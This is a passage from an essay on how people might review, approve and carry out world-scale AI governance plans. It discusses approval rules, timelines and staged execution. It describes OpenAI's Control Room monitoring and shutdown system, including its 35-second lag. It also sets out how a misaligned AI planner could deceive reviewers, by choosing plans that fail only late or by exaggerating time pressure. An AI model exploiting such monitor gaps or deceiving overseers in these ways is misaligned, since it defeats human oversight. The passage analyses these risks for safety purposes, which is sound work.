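A second reviewer finds problems that the first one misses, especially if the two are different from each other. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* examined reviews of scientific papers and found that criticisms from two humans overlapped 3.4 percent of the time, those from a human and an AI 5.1 percent, and those from two AIs 20.9 percent. Of the points that AI reviewers raised and no human did, 81.8 percent were correct. A panel of humans and AI systems should therefore catch more problems than a panel of AI systems alone.

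Catching more problems doesn't guarantee better decisions. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) reports what authors and reviewers thought when AAAI-26, a large AI conference, added AI reviews to the usual human ones. Although 53.9 percent found the AI reviews useful, only 13.8 percent said that one had changed their evaluation or interpretation of a paper, and 49.4 percent thought the AI had missed points a human would probably have caught. These are opinions, and nobody knows which papers deserved acceptance. Second reviewers of a plan would need to write down their judgment before hearing the first reviewer's, or they might just agree with it.

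Planting errors is a good way to measure how closely people review, as Anthropic's study with dangerous commands showed. Airports do the same when they insert pictures of weapons into X-ray scans of luggage. Anthropic's study wasn't designed to test whether people become more careful once they know that some errors are planted. Like AI critics, human reviewers might learn to tell planted errors from real ones.

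There is less evidence for training. Walsh recommends teaching people to recognize persuasive tactics, checking facts outside the chat, and having a separate AI criticize the answers, but the consultants' study didn't test any of these. Professionals seem to resist bad advice better in their own field, but that could be due more to years of experience and a stake in the result than to anything a short course could teach.

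Evidence is mixed on whether more time helps people review AI recommendations. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists' use of AI, reports that earlier studies disagree about whether time pressure increases automation bias, and that the answer may depend on the task. More hours spent clicking "approve" could make people less careful. Months of review would be more useful if people spent them running experiments, consulting outsiders and looking for information that the planner hadn't given them.

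## Approving a plan and carrying it out in stages

After reviewers finish assessing a plan, someone has to decide whether to carry it out. Who decides matters, because a government that would accept a halt to AI development under a treaty might go to war if a rival's laboratory imposed the same halt.

### Who may approve

*Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, by the AI researcher Andrew Critch (2022), gives two reasons why a laboratory does harm merely by intending to carry out a pivotal act. First, if it plans to destroy all the world's GPUs, for example, other laboratories will fear that it will destroy the world by mistake, and will hurry to carry out their own pivotal acts first. Second, the laboratory has to employ people who are willing to violate other companies' property rights and other countries' borders. Its chief executive would have to worry that one of them might leave with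 a copy of the AI on a thumb drive and use it for their own idea of the greater good.

Critch would rather have many institutions carry out the change together. His example is an "AI immune system", in which the whole internet becomes much more secure and a network of electromagnetic pulse emitters can disable any computers that seem to be running rogue AI. He would call this a pivotal act if one institution imposed it, and a pivotal process if several states and companies each designed, built or installed a part. With the process, the world would change piece by piece, and nobody would have to fear a single laboratory. Critch admits that the coordination would be very difficult and doesn't predict that it will succeed.

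Yudkowsky replied in the comments that the proposal sounds less frightening only because it is vague. He asked who would control the emitters, how they would monitor every computer in the world, and what would happen to countries that refused. Another commenter thought the emitters would probably still need explosive warheads, so a false alarm could mean firing a missile at China or Russia.

Yudkowsky is right that a drastic measure is still drastic when several parties share it. But Critch also objects to who carries it out, and rivals have less reason to race against a measure they helped design. The drawback is that a shared process can do only what its members will accept, and only as fast as they can agree. That may be too weak or too slow if Yudkowsky is right about how soon weaker developers catch up.

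The approval rule matters too. In an invented example, five governments review a plan independently. Each has a 90 percent chance of approving a good plan and a 10 percent chance of approving a catastrophic one.

| Rule | Catastrophic plan goes ahead | Good plan goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Any one government may act | 41% | Over 99.99% |
| Three of the five must approve | 0.9% | 99.1% |
| All five must approve | 0.001% | 59% |

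Requiring three approvals works well here, but less well if all five governments rely on the same AI's summary and so make the same mistakes. The rule also has to be enforceable. If all five have the full text of a plan that one of them could carry out alone, that government can ignore the rule and act without the others' approval, as in the first row. This danger is greater with a technology plan than with a treaty plan, because a treaty needs the others' consent anyway.

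A single company would struggle to get the world to accept its approval of a plan. On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. Its signatories say that Anthropic warns about AI that improves itself but "races to build it first", and that it is "not a safe AI company". *'Not a safe AI company'* (Constantin, 2026) reports the center's more specific charges that Anthropic presents self-improving AI to investors as an advantage, in February dropped its unilateral commitments to pause, and lobbied to weaken AI safety bills.

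More than 1,000 people had signed by 24 November, according to *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). The signatories included Nate Soares, who is now MIRI's president; Geoffrey Irving, who helped invent AI debate; and Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible.

When OpenAI announced in August that it was slowing down, Anthropic defended its own approach by pointing to a 186-page risk report and saying that a pause was unnecessary as long as its safeguards held, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed part of that report with access to private data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, and finds it plausible that those models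 had already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold.

An open petition can't measure how widely people distrust Anthropic, and its signatories probably have different objections. Some want AI development to stop, while Verdon wants it to go faster. But if people with such different views all distrust the company, Anthropic couldn't expect them to take its word that a plan for the whole world was safe. According to the statement's introduction, Anthropic's rivals are racing too, so people might not trust them either.

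### How much time a lead allows

Approval takes longer when more people are involved, and there may be little time. METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's research between August and October 2026. It estimated that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the current acceleration to help from AI.

The estimate is uncertain. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on the analysis, and falls to 1.4 when it includes other laboratories' models. Readers also can't check much of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other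 developers move faster.

The AI Futures Project shortened its forecasts largely because of this estimate. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) now forecasts that AI able to replace a company's best human researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. In August, even the team's most aggressive forecaster gave this only a 50 percent chance of happening before 2029. The team also gives a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. They published quickly and warn that their modelling may contain errors. Their methods give dates from February 2027 to mid-2028, and most depend on recent trends continuing.

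Christiano had long expected a fairly gradual transition. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that he now thinks AI could take over within 6 to 12 months and wants developers to pause until alignment and security are much better. Many others remain sceptical.

Suppose the leading developer stops to review a plan while its rivals carry on. The time it has for review is at most

(lead in months at the rival's old pace ÷ rival's speed-up) − months needed to carry out the plan

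Greenblatt's Plan C assumed a lead of two to nine months. If the nearest rival is nine months behind at its old pace, it will catch up in 6.4 months if it now moves 1.4 times as fast, or in 4.5 months if it moves twice as fast. If the plan takes three months to carry out, the 4.5-month case leaves only six weeks to review it, and a two-month lead is too short to carry it out even without a review.

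People could gain time by making a pause the first step of the plan. Lifland and colleagues favour an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) describes a less drastic proposal, in which developers would agree on a series of capability thresholds and show that they have adequate safeguards before crossing each one. If its rivals follow the same rules, a company can spend longer on review with less risk of losing its lead. OpenAI hasn't said where the thresholds would be or how a developer would pass the check.

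Reviewers shouldn't rely on the planner's estimate of how long they have to decide. If its training rewarded it for getting plans approved, it may have learned that people approve more readily when they think time is short. An estimate from people with no stake in the plan would be safer.

### One step at a time

People can carry out the plan in steps and stop if the results differ from what they predicted. They should write down each prediction before taking the step, because otherwise people who want to continue will find it easy to explain away a bad result.

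Stopping a plan helps only if it leaves the world in a tolerable state, which is what an "abortable" plan is meant to ensure. According to Arbital, an AI carrying out a task should ask its users before it develops any new technology or takes control of new resources. It can also ask when a situation is ambiguous, provided it recognizes the ambiguity. A written plan could include the same rule by naming the points at which the people carrying it out must come back for approval.

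The first steps of a treaty plan might look like this, with invented figures.

| Step | Prediction | Reason to stop | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Each government hides chips at home and sends its own inspectors to look for them | Inspectors find at least 80% | They find fewer than half | Nothing to undo |
| 2. Both governments pause their largest training runs for 60 days | Power use falls at known data centres | It stays high at one of them | Restart the runs |
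| 3. They exchange lists of their data centres | The lists match what each side's intelligence agencies already know | A large site is missing | Impossible |
| 4. They move their chips into monitored buildings | At least 99% of the chips arrive | A shipment disappears | Return the chips, over several months |
| 5. They impose sanctions on a country that refuses to join | It opens talks within six months | It mobilizes its army | Lift the sanctions, though the country may still retaliate |

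The first irreversible step is step 3, the exchange of data centre lists, though it might look like routine paperwork. Neither government can make the other forget where its data centres are, and the lists would be useful for planning an attack. Before the exchange, the two governments would lose a few months at most by abandoning the plan, so the most thorough review should come just before it. They could also make the step smaller by exchanging the lists for one region first.

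Step 4 can be reversed, but interrupting it could be dangerous. Suppose China has moved 60 percent of its chips into monitored buildings and the United States only 20 percent when someone calls a halt. China is now more exposed than before, and it may not trust the United States to wait while China takes its chips back. Moving equal shares in small batches would avoid this. More generally, each step should end in a position that everyone can tolerate for a while.

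Some unexpected results will be false alarms. Suppose a sound plan has 20 steps, each with an independent 10 percent chance of an unexpected result. If people stop whenever one occurs, they have an 88 percent chance of stopping at least once (1 − 0.9²⁰). If every stop ended the plan, they would rarely finish a plan like this. They could instead pause while they investigate, and decide beforehand how long to wait and who may restart the plan.

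### Plans that fail only at the end

Carrying out a plan in stages protects people only if a bad plan goes wrong early enough for them to notice and stop it. Each successful stage raises the odds that the plan is sound, much as passing a screen does.

Suppose reviewers think a plan is as likely to be sound as flawed, and each step succeeds 90 percent of the time if the plan is sound and 60 percent of the time if it is flawed. Each success then multiplies the odds that the plan is sound by 0.9 ÷ 0.6, or 1.5. After five successes, those odds have risen from 1 to about 7.6, which is a probability of 88 percent. But if the flaw affects only the last step, the first five steps are just as likely to succeed either way, so their success leaves the probability at 50 percent.

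In the treaty plan, all five steps might go well and inspectors might find nothing wrong for seven years. In the eighth year, one government could secretly train a superintelligence with a new algorithm that needs fewer chips than the treaty covers. If that government decided to cheat only that year, its earlier conduct would have shown no sign of it. By then the other governments may have closed their own AI projects and lost the people who could have responded.

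A misaligned planner could deliberately choose a plan that goes wrong only in its later stages. It also writes the predictions that people check each step against, so it can make sure the early ones come true. Even if the planner is not trying to deceive anyone, its search may favour such plans if people reject every plan that goes wrong early and keep the rest.

Reviewers could ask the planner and a separate AI critic how the plan might fail in its later stages, and what early signs people would see. For example, a government preparing to cheat might move its best AI researchers into secret work a year beforehand, which interviews could reveal. If a late failure would have no early signs, the plan's first steps give no evidence about whether it will happen. In that case, people should be as confident in the whole plan before taking the first irreversible step as they would need to be to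 carry it out all at once.

### What carries over from AI development

AI companies already use stages, reviews and emergency stops for their own models. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes how the company contains a model in an isolated environment during research, then lets staff use it under close monitoring, and only later releases it to the public. The company requires a review before each move to wider use.

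OpenAI is also developing *safety cases*, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, about how risky something is. Aviation and nuclear power already use them. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which OpenAI published in September, says developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" because each new level of ability brings behaviour that is hard to foresee.

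A system called Control Room can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a report on a Chinese news site, explains how it works:

1. A monitoring model watches the reasoning and actions of the model in training.
2. If it detects a serious problem, it sends the job's identification number to Control Room.
3. The next time the job asks for more model output, the system checks whether it still has permission, and refuses.

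The delay can reach 35 seconds because the system stores permissions briefly instead of checking them at every request. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, model output also stops if Control Room itself fails.

Safety cases would work fairly well for a treaty plan too. Its supporters could set out why they expect each step to be safe, what evidence they have, and which assumptions they can't test. The assumptions could still be false, but critics would have specific claims to challenge, and reviewers could reopen the case whenever a prediction failed.

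Review before wider use would also carry over to the parts of a plan that people can try on a small scale. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a case from July in which a small number of staff used a model built for long tasks, and it failed in ways that earlier tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, added new tests and monitoring, and then restored limited access. Governments could try inspections at three data centres before extending them to three hundred. A worldwide halt would be harder to test this way, because trying it in a few countries would not show how the rest would respond.

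The 35-second halt would carry over least to a treaty plan. It works because every job needs continued permission from one central system, and most of a treaty plan has no such system. An army that has mobilized doesn't need the planner's permission to continue, and neither does a company that has moved its researchers abroad. Control Room could stop the planner from writing more, but not the people carrying out what it has already written. Even for software, 35 seconds is long enough to send a dangerous design to someone else, which is one reason to keep a model off the internet.

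Chips are an exception. Governments could require AI chips to renew a licence every week and shut down without one, much as research jobs at OpenAI lose access when Control Room fails. If the inspectors left or the treaty collapsed, training would stop unless someone found a way around the licence requirement. But the requirement would also shut down chips that run hospitals and power grids, so the plan would have to specify which of those chips may keep working and who decides.
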